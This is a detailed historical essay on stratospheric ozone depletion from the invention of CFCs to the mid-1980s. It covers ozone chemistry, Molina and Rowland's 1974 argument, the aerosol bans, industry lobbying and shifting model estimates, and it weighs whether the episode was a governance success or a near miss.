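# Ozone depletion as a governance success and as a narrowly avoided catastrophe

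## The ozone layer, CFCs and the two readings of the episode, 1928 to 1974

Ozone depletion is the loss of ozone from the stratosphere, which lies between about 15 and 50 km up. Its main cause is a group of industrial chemicals that carry chlorine and bromine to that height. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that were used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents from the 1930s onward. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, calculated that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which shields life at the surface from harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported that much of the ozone over one Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, and the region of loss soon became known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987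 and later tightened it several times, and the world stopped making nearly all of these chemicals under it.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Those who read it as a success say it shows that global rules can restrain a dangerous technology in time. CFCs were useful and profitable, their damage was invisible, and the scientists who first warned about them had only a calculation as evidence. Even so, the industry had almost disappeared within a generation. Jehn (2026) reports that the controlled substances have been cut by almost 100%. That figure fits production, but CFCs already in the air will remain there for decades. Jehn also reports that 197 countries have joined the treaty, including every country that ever produced significant amounts of these chemicals. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, treats the treaty as proof that governments can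 also act quickly and effectively on some of the pollutants that warm the climate.

On the near-miss reading, the good outcome depended heavily on luck, and the episode shows how late societies notice danger. Industry had been selling CFCs for more than forty years before anyone worked out where they ended up. Even then, scientists "much underestimated" the problem until the Antarctic measurements of 1985, according to *Emission to kill* (2001) by Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone. He added that nobody had expected the worst loss in the place farthest from where people release the gases. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) tells the popular version of the story, in which the chemical company DuPont happened to base its products on chlorine when it might have used bromine, which destroys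 far more ozone atom for atom. People now argue over which reading applies to AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe.

### How sunlight makes and unmakes ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. On average, it makes up three of every ten million molecules in the atmosphere (Rowland, 2006, *Stratospheric ozone depletion*). About 90% of it is between 10 and 50 km up, and the ozone layer is the band from roughly 15 to 35 km where most of it lies. Together, ozone and ordinary oxygen absorb all of the sun's ultraviolet light at wavelengths below 290 nanometres. Some light between 290 and 320 nanometres, the range known as UV-B, always reaches the ground. More gets through when there is less ozone overhead,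 so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and eye damage. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the 1995 award, animals and plants could not exist on land without the ozone layer.

The absorbed light also turns into heat, which is why the stratosphere gets warmer with height while the air below it gets colder. Warm air above cold air mixes poorly, and the stratosphere takes several years to turn over, so whatever reaches it tends to stay for a while.

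In 1930 the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman explained the existence of the layer with four reactions:

- O₂ + ultraviolet light (below 242 nanometres) → O + O
- O + O₂ → O₃ (a bystander molecule carries off the surplus energy)
- O₃ + light → O + O₂
- O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

When light splits an ozone molecule, the freed oxygen atom almost always joins an O₂ molecule at once and makes ozone again, so the net effect is only to turn light into heat. Chemists therefore count ozone and single oxygen atoms together as "odd oxygen". The total rises by two when sunlight splits an O₂ molecule, and falls by two when an oxygen atom reacts with an ozone molecule and both become ordinary oxygen. The amount of ozone in the layer depends on the balance between this production and loss, so anything that speeds up the loss will thin the layer even though the sun keeps making ozone as fast as before.

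Scientists measure the ozone over a given place in Dobson units. One hundred units is the amount that would form a layer 1 mm thick if all the ozone overhead were brought down to surface pressure and 0 °C. The global average is about 300 units, or 3 mm, according to Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*. The unit is named after Gordon Dobson of Oxford, who began regular measurements in the 1920s with an instrument that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it barely absorbs. Dobson found that the amount overhead changed from day to day and month to month. Measurements from later stations showed that it was nearly constant in the tropics but varied strongly with the seasons farther from the equator, peaking at the end of winter. This natural variation makes a loss of a few per cent hard to detect.

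### A refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison

A mechanical refrigerator evaporates a fluid, which absorbs heat, and then compresses it back into a liquid. In the 1920s, the fluids that did this well were hazardous in a home. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) lists sulphur dioxide, methyl formate, ammonia and methyl chloride among those used in early household machines. All are toxic and most can burn. Engineers thought sulphur dioxide manageable because people can smell it well below the dangerous level. In 1922, one seller advertised propane as the "odorless safety refrigerant", apparently because it is not poisonous. A speaker at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recalled severe accidents in homes where families slept close to these machines.

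Charles Kettering ran research at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and told the chemist Thomas Midgley that the industry needed a new refrigerant to progress. Kettering wanted a stable, nontoxic, nonflammable fluid that boiled between 0 and −40 °C. Midgley and two colleagues, Albert Henne and Robert MacNeary, went through the periodic table and ruled out metals, whose compounds do not evaporate; the noble gases, which boil at far too low a temperature; and elements that mostly form poisonous or unstable compounds. That left eight elements: carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. Flammability and toxicity seemed to decline toward fluorine's corner of the table, so the team tried small carbon compounds containing chlorine and fluorine. They made the first in 1928. Commercial production of CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) began in 1931 and of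 CFC-11 (CCl₃F) in 1932, and customers came to know the family as Freon.

Stability was a selling point because a refrigerant circulates through the same system for years and is useless if it decomposes there. The safety checks of the period supported the salesmen's claims. In 1939 the American standard for refrigerating systems began to sort refrigerants into groups, and many CFCs were placed in the safest one because they did not burn and a short exposure did guinea pigs little harm. Those tests were sensible for a leak into a room, but they did not cover what the gas did after it left the building.

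Freon held 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, but its larger market came later, when DuPont found that it was an ideal propellant for spray cans. By 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered cans a year. Manufacturers also used CFCs to cool cars, clean electronic parts and blow plastic foam. Rowland estimates that demand grew 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, or about elevenfold over the period. Spray cans also released the gas straight into the air when used, whereas a refrigerator holds it until it leaks or someone scraps it.

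### Missing ozone and supersonic aircraft

From the 1950s on, better measurements suggested that the atmosphere held perhaps half as much ozone as Chapman's reactions implied. Chapman's account of how ozone forms looked sound, so atmospheric chemists reasoned that some further process had to be removing it.

The likely culprits were free radicals, molecules or atoms with an odd number of electrons. They react readily, and when one of them reacts with an ordinary molecule, the products still include a radical, so the chain carries on. A radical present in tiny amounts can in this way destroy a great deal of ozone. Researchers first suspected radicals made from water vapour, but these turned out to matter mostly at the top of the stratosphere, above most of the ozone. In 1970 Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides could account for the gap:

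- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen, and the NO comes out unchanged. Crutzen traced the NO to nitrous oxide, a gas that microbes in soil and sea give off. Like CFCs, nitrous oxide hardly reacts with anything near the ground, so it survives long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where it breaks up. The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone told Physics Today's *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995) that nobody before Crutzen had realised that reactive chemicals could travel to the stratosphere in an inert form.

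Rowland recounts that at a symposium in Heidelberg in 1969, the ozone specialist Dütsch described the chemistry of the stratosphere with 17 reactions among eight substances, made only of hydrogen and oxygen, and said that no other reactions were important there. By 1974 the ozone debate centred on nitrogen and chlorine, neither of which was on his list.

Nitrogen oxides became a public concern because of aircraft. Boeing in the United States and the makers of Concorde in Britain and France were planning supersonic airliners that would cruise in the stratosphere, at 17 to 20 km, and people spoke of selling as many as 500 of each. Hot engines produce nitrogen oxides from ordinary air. Crutzen and, independently, Harold Johnston of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that large fleets could deplete the ozone layer. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding the Boeing project.

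Johnston told Physics Today that Congress had already decided by the time the Berkeley study was finished, and critics of the aircraft also objected to its sonic booms. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of an early victory for ozone science, and for the success reading, than it first appears. The dispute's more lasting result was knowledge, because Congress ordered a large research effort, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran from 1971 to 1974. Crutzen recalled to Gräslund (2000), in *Paul J. Crutzen*, that at most a handful of scientists had been studying the ozone layer before the aircraft question brought in funding.

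Even so, almost none of that work dealt with chlorine. The exception was by Cicerone and Richard Stolarski, who worked out in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone in a cycle like the one for nitrogen oxides. They considered hydrogen chloride from volcanoes, which they concluded would not supply much, and from the rockets of the planned space shuttle, but they did not connect the cycle to spray cans.

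### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist who had invented a very sensitive detector for trace gases, supplied the missing information. Coupled to a gas chromatograph, a device that separates a mixture into its components, the detector improved the measurement of some compounds by a factor of a million. Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air of western Ireland, even when the wind was blowing in from the Atlantic. On a voyage of the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica in 1971, every sample contained it, at 40 to 70 parts per trillion. CFC-11 has no known natural source, and these measurements implied that the atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made, so nearly all of it was still in the air.

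Lovelock published the measurements in 1973 and valued the gases mainly as harmless tracers that would let meteorologists follow the movement of air around the globe. The paper stated that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard", a phrase that McLinden and Huber quote along with the remark that CFC-11 "does not disturb the environment". This was correct for anyone breathing the air, since an inert gas is not toxic at a few dozen parts per trillion. The mistake was to assume that gases that were inert near the ground were inert everywhere, though this was not a careless assumption given the chemistry that specialists knew in 1973.

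Rowland heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered whether scientists knew enough basic chemistry to predict what would become of such a molecule. The following year he added the question to his yearly funding request to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had been paying for work on radioactivity. The commission agreed, provided the money came out of the existing budget. Molina joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher later in 1973 and picked the CFC problem from several on offer. Neither had significant experience with the atmosphere. Supporters of the near-miss reading can fairly point out how easily this work might not have happened, though Stolarski and Cicerone were already studying the chlorine cycle, and somebody else might well have connected it to CFCs within a few years.

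### Molina and Rowland's argument

Molina and Rowland began by looking for a sink, meaning any process that removes the gas from the air. Rowland describes three that remove most substances released at ground level. Coloured gases absorb visible sunlight and break apart, as chlorine gas does within about an hour in daylight. Gases that dissolve well in water, such as hydrogen chloride, come down in the rain within a few months. Almost everything with a bond between carbon and hydrogen reacts with hydroxyl, the radical HO that does most of the cleaning in the lower atmosphere, which is why methyl chloride lasts only a little over a year on average. The properties that Kettering had asked for protect CFCs from all three processes. CFCs are transparent to the light that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water, and have no hydrogen for hydroxyl to attack.

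That left very short ultraviolet light. CFC-11 absorbs wavelengths below about 230 nanometres and breaks when it does so, releasing a chlorine atom:

- CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

Oxygen and ozone block those wavelengths lower down, so a molecule meets them only after drifting up to around 30 km, above more than 98% of the atmosphere. The break-up rates that Molina and Rowland estimated imply that a CFC-11 molecule held at 30 km would last a little over a month, and one held at 20 km about ten years. Only a tiny fraction of the molecules are high enough to be broken up at any given moment, so the average molecule lasts for decades. Molina and Rowland calculated average lifetimes of roughly 40 to 60 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. By 2006, Rowland could report measured values of 45 and 100 years.

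Next they asked what the freed chlorine atom would do. At 30 km it is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, the main alternative, and the reaction with ozone starts a cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂
- Net result: O₃ + O → O₂ + O₂

The net result is the same as that of Chapman's loss reaction, but the process is much faster. The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second removes an oxygen atom that would otherwise have become ozone and releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle.

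About one time in a thousand, the chlorine atom reacts with methane instead of ozone and forms hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle, can also combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these molecules reservoir compounds because they hold chlorine in a harmless form without removing it from the stratosphere. Hydroxyl breaks up hydrogen chloride and sunlight breaks up chlorine nitrate, and the chlorine can then destroy ozone again. Eventually it sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total. At about a thousand molecules between reactions with methane, that implies roughly a hundred returns from the reservoirs.

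Multiplied by CFC emissions of around a million tons a year, this effect was no longer small. Molina and Rowland compared it with the effect at issue in the dispute over supersonic aircraft. An earlier study had forecast that nitric oxide from supersonic flight would cause a 6% loss of ozone. If CFC production stayed at its 1972 level, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms into the stratosphere each second as the number of nitric oxide molecules estimated in that study. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does.

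### Why both the harm and the recovery come late

The long lifetimes have a consequence that a simple balance makes clear. Let *B* be the amount of a CFC in the air, *E* the amount released each year and *τ* its average lifetime in years. Then

*dB/dt = E − B/τ*

If annual emissions, *E*, stay constant, the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere, *B*, rises until removal matches release. At that point *B = Eτ*, where *τ* is the CFC's atmospheric lifetime. In the early 1970s the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. If a CFC lasts 50 to 150 years, the atmosphere will eventually hold 50 to 150 years' worth, or 10 to 30 times as much, the range Molina and Rowland gave. So even if the world had frozen its emissions in 1974, CFCs would have kept accumulating well into the twenty-first century.

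Even if emissions stop completely, the amount of gas in the atmosphere falls slowly. With *E* at zero, the amount left after *t* years is *B* multiplied by *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so about 90% remains after a decade and half remains after about 70 years. The effect on ozone is also delayed at the start because the gas takes time to rise. Molina and Rowland concluded in 1974 that if chlorine were ever observed destroying ozone, the damage could be expected to worsen for some time afterwards, even if emissions had fallen in the meantime. Waiting to measure harm before acting would therefore make further harm unavoidable.

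### What the theory forecast, and what it missed

The forecast was for a slow, moderate loss of ozone. If emissions stayed at the level of the early 1970s, total ozone would settle below its natural level, by 10% or more according to Rowland and by 7 to 13% according to Physics Today. A 10% loss, about 30 Dobson units, would take many decades. If emissions kept growing as they had been, the loss would be larger. Most of the destruction would occur high up, and at 35 to 40 km chlorine would destroy at least as much ozone as the natural cycles. The second step of the chlorine cycle needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce lower down. There, chlorine monoxide more often reacts with nitric oxide, in a sequence that ends by re-forming the ozone. Molina and Rowland thought the prospect serious enough to recommend a worldwide ban on producing CFCs. The first bans came later in the decade and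 covered only spray cans in a few countries.

Ozone loss had probably already begun at the height where the theory predicted it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used 16 runs of an atmospheric model to estimate when an observer with today's satellites, watching from 1950, could first have distinguished human-caused depletion from natural variation. The earliest date was 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause of this early depletion was carbon tetrachloride, not CFCs. American industry had used this solvent since at least 1914, and in 1950 it supplied about 69% of human-made equivalent chlorine, a measure that adds chlorine and bromine, with bromine weighted for its greater effect on ozone. By 1974, human-caused depletion might have been detectable across nearly the whole upper stratosphere.

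This supports the near-miss reading to a degree, since the damage began some 17 years before the theory appeared, though it was very small. Dobson's instruments measured the total column of ozone, in which natural variation in the 1950s was at least twice as large as the simulated loss at every latitude, so the stations of the day could not have detected the loss. The early signal was clear only at a height where nobody could yet measure ozone.

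The 1974 theory gave no reason to expect the Antarctic hole. It predicted that the greatest losses would occur far above the bulk of the ozone layer and build up over decades, whereas over Antarctica ozone disappears within weeks, in the lower stratosphere, where it is normally most plentiful. The cycle Molina and Rowland had described would run very slowly there, because the sun is low in the polar spring and there are few free oxygen atoms at that height. Crutzen told Gräslund that no model predicted the hole and that researchers had thought of the region as a "dead part of the world" where ozone was as stable as it could be. The missing chemistry takes place on the particles of clouds that form in very cold polar air. Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases in their calculations, and they acknowledged in their 1974 paper that scientists knew almost nothing about how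 chlorine might react on solid or liquid particles in the stratosphere.

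## From the aerosol bans to the stall in CFC regulation, 1974 to 1985

Molina and Rowland published their argument in *Nature* in June 1974, and for a few months it attracted little attention. They recalled in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (Rowland and Molina, 2001) that they had expected a big reaction. In hindsight Molina found the lack of one unsurprising, since the paper was about an invisible gas, an invisible layer and invisible rays. In September they presented the argument at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and added that people ought to stop releasing CFCs. This time the press covered the story, mainly because of spray cans. By Molina's estimate the average American home held 30 or 40 of them, and readers learned that they might be polluting the planet each time they pressed the button. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives held hearings that December.

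The federal government set up a committee from 14 agencies and paid for a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences. In 1975 the committee concluded that the argument looked valid and that the government would probably have to regulate CFCs unless the Academy found something wrong with the science. This put the burden of proof on the doubters, even though nobody had yet observed the harm.

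### DuPont's promise and the consumer response

DuPont had the most to lose. It owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Its officials told Congress that waiting two or three years for more research was safe, and a spokesman estimated that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. The officials also publicly promised that DuPont would stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

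This promise committed DuPont to less than it seemed to, because the company did not say who would judge the research or what would count as a demonstration. *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company, quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine in July 1975. In 1979 DuPont was still pointing out that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. That was true, but it made the promise weak, because Molina and Rowland had already warned that by the time anyone could measure a loss, more would be unavoidable.

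The manufacturers paid for serious research. Block, Magid and Ward (1985), in *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere*, date the industry's joint programme to 1972, two years before the ozone hypothesis, when DuPont invited other producers to a seminar because users were releasing nearly a billion pounds of CFCs a year. By June 1985 the programme had committed about $16.9 million to research projects. British researchers had by then published the Antarctic ozone losses, but the industry still held that any consensus must rest on "convincing measurements and evaluations, not theory alone", and that there was time to make the measurements without significant risk.

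Buyers of spray cans acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would phase CFCs out of its sprays. Other consumer companies followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these decisions put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans, and New York required labels on cans that contained them.

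Replacing CFCs in aerosols was easy. Companies could sell a pump spray, a roll-on or a can with hydrocarbon propellant, and customers hardly noticed. When defenders of CFCs argued that the chemicals were very safe to use, Rowland remembered, Molina answered that he had never heard of anyone swallowing a roll-on deodorant.

### The bans of 1978

The Academy had planned to report in April 1976, but new work by Molina and Rowland delayed it by about six months. They had assumed that chlorine nitrate, one of the reservoir compounds, would be too scarce in the stratosphere to matter. When they made some and tested it, they found that it could survive there long enough to be important, so modellers had to redo their calculations. The report came out in two volumes, which Rowland summed up as "yes" and "but". The first volume was enough for the regulators. In October 1976 the head of the Food and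 Drug Administration announced plans for warning labels on spray cans, and on 17 March 1978 three federal agencies jointly banned the propellants, as EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* recounts. The ban covered uses that the agencies considered nonessential. Sweden had acted first, on 23 January, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). Canada and other Scandinavian countries also restricted spray cans, but most of the world did not.

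These bans are good evidence for seeing ozone depletion as a governance success. The American ban came less than four years after the paper, when the whole case for acting rested on laboratory chemistry and a model. It also targeted roughly a third of world CFC use, since the United States used about half of the world's supply and put about two-thirds of that into spray cans. But this was the easiest third to cut, because spray cans were a convenience and shops already sold cheap alternatives.

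### Production falls and then recovers

The table gives world output in thousands of tonnes. The production figures come from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry compilation, and the breakdown by use combines UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). The last column shows CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts, for which annual figures begin in 1980. Manufacturers supplied the data, but AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of CFC-11 and CFC-12 through 1991* (1992) shows that producers in some countries did not take part, so true world output was somewhat higher.

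| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12, total | Spray cans | Refrigeration and air conditioning | Foams | Other uses | CFC-113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 813 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1975 | 695 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1976 | 751 | 432 | 155 | 112 | 52 | – |
| 1977 | 703 | 351 | 181 | 141 | 31 | – |
| 1978 | 681 | 307 | 187 | 146 | 41 | – |
| 1979 | 647 | 255 | 195 | 165 | 32 | – |
| 1980 | 640 | 243 | 191 | 173 | 32 | 104 |
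| 1981 | 638 | 222 | 195 | 185 | 37 | 109 |
| 1982 | 599 | 208 | 180 | 177 | 34 | 113 |
| 1983 | 647 | 212 | 201 | 195 | 39 | 133 |
| 1984 | 694 | 219 | 211 | 223 | 41 | 171 |
| 1985 | 703 | 220 | 212 | 231 | 40 | 187 |

Output of the two main CFCs fell by 26% between 1974 and 1982, but consumers and regulators did not cause all of the decline. The steepest drop came in 1975, during a recession, when production of HCFC-22, a related refrigerant that nobody was campaigning against, also fell, by 10%. Their effect on CFC sales for spray cans is clearer. Those sales fell by 19% in 1977, before any national ban, though companies could by then see that bans were coming, and by 1982 they were less than half their 1976 level.

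Other uses of CFCs kept growing while spray-can sales fell. Foam makers' purchases doubled between 1976 and 1985 and overtook spray-can use in 1984. Use in refrigeration and air conditioning grew by more than a third, and use of CFC-113 grew by 80% in five years. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) show the same trend in the European Community, where the supply of CFC-113 and its relative CFC-114 rose from about 23,500 tonnes in 1976 to 53,600 in 1984. Once spray-can sales stopped falling, growth in the other uses pushed up total output, and production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by about 5% a year between 1982 and 1985.

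Because CFC-11 and CFC-12 last for decades in the atmosphere, their cumulative production matters more than any single year's output. According to AFEAS figures, manufacturers made 7.5 million tonnes of the two gases through 1974 and another 7.4 million from 1975 to 1985. When the treaty negotiations began, most of that second amount was still in the air, or in equipment and foam that would eventually leak. That cumulative production nearly doubled despite an early warning is one of the stronger facts supporting the near-miss reading.

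### The notice of October 1980

American regulators expected this growth. On 7 October 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency says what it is considering and asks for comment. Rabin, a law professor who had just spent a year at the agency, described the plan in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981).

The Academy's latest estimate was the agency's main reason for concern. If emissions stayed at their 1977 level, the ozone layer would eventually lose 16.5% of its ozone, plus or minus 11.5 percentage points, with half of the loss coming within about 35 years. If emissions grew by 7% a year, the Academy estimated a three-in-four chance that the eventual loss would exceed 30%. It expected a 16.5% loss to cause several hundred thousand more cases of the less dangerous skin cancers in the United States, and several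 thousand more cases of melanoma a year.

EPA considered waiting, freezing production or cutting it substantially, and chose the freeze. It went no further because the United States now accounted for only about a third of world emissions. It calculated that an immediate American cut of 70% would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26% if other countries did nothing. Officials also worried that a large American cut might make foreign governments think the problem was smaller than it was. They proposed to freeze American production and cut it later, when other producing countries took matching steps.

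To enforce the freeze, the agency leaned towards marketable permits, a system that economists had discussed for years but no regulator had tried. EPA would issue a fixed number of permits, measured by chlorine content, and companies could trade them, so that CFCs would go to the users who valued them most. The Rand Corporation, a research institute working for the agency, had found that conventional standards would cost about twice as much for the same reduction and would not cover car air conditioning or building insulation. It also found that auctioning the permits would have a political drawback, because buyers would pay the government more than $1.5 billion over ten years.

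No rule followed the notice. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to oppose the plan, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for wider controls. The notice had included, or at least amounted to, a finding that CFCs endangered the public. *Clean Air Warrior*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argues that the Clean Air Act obliged EPA to act on that finding. The group sued and eventually won a settlement that required EPA to decide about domestic production by 1986, a deadline that mattered later. This is the group's account of its own lawsuit.

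DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified several possible replacements, but the company judged them all too toxic or too expensive. McLinden and Huber note that one manufacturer had named HFC-134a and HCFC-123, two of the eventual successors, as early as 1977, and that other chemists had described HFC-134a in 1936. Developing substitutes technically and commercially was therefore a bigger obstacle than discovering them. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Their projected prices were five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

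The aerosol ban had made it harder for substitutes to compete with CFCs on price. With the spray-can market gone, American producers had too many factories and could not raise CFC prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Customers had little reason to pay more for substitutes. The low prices also meant that DuPont earned little from CFCs, which later made it easier for the company to change its position on regulation.

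### Why the Academy's estimates kept moving

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the US National Academy of Sciences had raised its estimate of ozone depletion from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979. A British government report of the time doubted that such estimates meant much, given how poorly ozone depletion was understood. The Academy lowered its estimate to 5–7% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984.

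Most of this came from changes in the chemistry. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, 1985) traces it through calculations from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Almost every year, modellers there calculated the effect of releasing CFC-11 and CFC-12 steadily at the 1974 rate, using the reaction rates chemists accepted at the time. The predicted ozone loss was 14% in the 1975 calculation, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985.

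Chlorine nitrate belongs to the first part of this series. A new reservoir compound in a model lowers the calculated loss, because less chlorine is free to attack ozone at any moment. After 1977 the main cause was a different one. Chemists were revising the rates of reactions among the hydrogen oxides, the family of radicals that includes hydroxyl, and these rates determine how much hydroxyl the model contains at around 25 km. Hydroxyl takes part in two reactions that affect the result:

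- OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl
- OH + NO₂ → HNO₃ (a bystander molecule carries off the surplus energy)

Hydroxyl reacts with hydrogen chloride, freeing chlorine from its main reservoir. It also converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which stops the nitrogen dioxide from destroying ozone but also from binding chlorine monoxide into chlorine nitrate. So when laboratory reaction rates implied more hydroxyl, the estimated ozone loss from CFCs rose and the estimated loss from the nitrogen oxides in supersonic aircraft exhaust fell. In 1978 the Livermore model showed a large fleet of these aircraft adding 4% to the ozone layer, whereas the 1974 version had shown a 10% loss. Later measurements lowered the calculated hydroxyl, and both estimates moved back. Measuring hydroxyl directly between 20 and 30 km would have resolved much of the uncertainty, but Johnston and colleagues were still calling for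 such measurements in 1985.

The lower figures of the early 1980s were honest results, but they were an incomplete measure of the danger, partly because they assumed constant emissions. In one model that Johnston and colleagues describe, emissions at the 1985 level led to an eventual ozone loss of 5%, while emissions 3.5 times as high led to a loss of 40% with the recommended reaction rates. At the growth rate of 1982 to 1985, production would have reached that higher level in about 24 years.

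They were also averages over the whole column of air. With emissions constant at the 1980 rate, most of the models in the 1985 assessment showed ozone at 40 km falling by around 60%, but total ozone falling by less than a tenth, because much of the ozone lies lower down and some models showed it increasing there. Rising methane and carbon dioxide also offset part of the loss, and in a few calculations all of it. The Academy complained in its 1982 report that research had "focused too narrowly" on the total. The titles of its reports changed with the results, from "reduction" of stratospheric ozone in 1982 to "changes" in 1984.

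The most serious omission from the models was the reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which turns two harmless reservoirs of chlorine into an active form. Molina and Rowland had tested for it in 1976 with a colleague, John Spencer. The gases had already reacted when they took their first measurement, five minutes later, but a reaction that took five minutes would have been too slow to matter. In 1984 Haruo Sato repeated the test in Rowland's laboratory with an instrument that could take a reading every second, and the chlorine nitrate was gone within one second. When Rowland and his collaborators put a reaction that fast into the Livermore model, the calculated eventual ozone loss rose from 4% to 32%.

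There was no evidence at the time that this happened in the stratosphere. Chemists suspected that the container walls were speeding up the reaction, and Block and colleagues list an industry-funded project that used large chambers to keep the walls from interfering. That was sensible for studying reactions between gases, but a reaction on solid surfaces turned out to be what frees the chlorine over Antarctica.

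### Which explanation of the stall fits the order of events

Maxwell and Briscoe say that falling estimates of ozone loss undermined the case for wider regulation, and the dates partly support this. Rabin noted that by a January 1981 workshop in Brussels, new reaction rates had already lowered the Academy's estimate from 16.5% to about 10%. However, the American government had banned spray-can propellants when the estimate was 7.5%, and it did nothing in 1982, when the estimate was 5 to 7%. The size of the estimate cannot explain both the ban and the later inaction. European governments had also rejected an American-style ban even when the estimate was at its highest. I suspect the estimate's instability did more harm, because it had doubled and then fallen by more than half, which gave anyone following it an excuse to wait for the next report.

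The change of administration came in the same month as the Brussels workshop, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Politics probably had an effect of its own, since it took a lawsuit to make EPA commit to a decision, but it is not the whole explanation. Public interest had already faded after 1978, once people thought the problem had gone away with the spray cans, and American politics cannot explain what European governments did.

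Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the change. The industry had fought the aerosol ban with a well-funded campaign and lost. Its new Alliance had a much easier task, and Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the Alliance was even necessary, because by then so few people were pressing for more controls.

The price of substitutes explains why regulation covered CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators. It explains the timing of the stall less well, because spray cans had cheap alternatives and refrigerators did not in both 1975 and 1982. The price was also partly a result of the stall. DuPont saw no market for expensive replacements while CFCs remained legal. Only governments could create that market, but they were reluctant to act without replacements.

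Nobody observed a loss of ozone during these years. Statisticians searched the records for the United States and Europe and, as Rowland recalled, found no evidence of one for 11 years after 1974. The lack of an observed loss cannot explain why governments acted and then stopped, since it was the same in both periods. But it left the calculations as the only evidence, so each revision of a reaction rate could change the political argument.

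The production trend fits the dates well. Output fell until 1982, which made the problem seem to be shrinking. According to a later National Academies text, the return to growth of several per cent a year was one of the main reasons for renewed interest in controls. The most likely explanation is that the United States had used up its cheap option by 1978. The next step required costly substitutes and the cooperation of other countries, and in 1981 the lower estimates and a new administration removed the pressure to attempt it.

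### Europe's cap and the Vienna Convention

Cooperation was slow because European governments preferred a different measure. The European Community was by then the largest producer and exporter of CFCs, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), and it waited until 1980 to require a 30% cut in CFC use in spray cans from the 1976 level. It also froze production capacity, but producers with unused capacity could still increase output. Companies such as Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans, while American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

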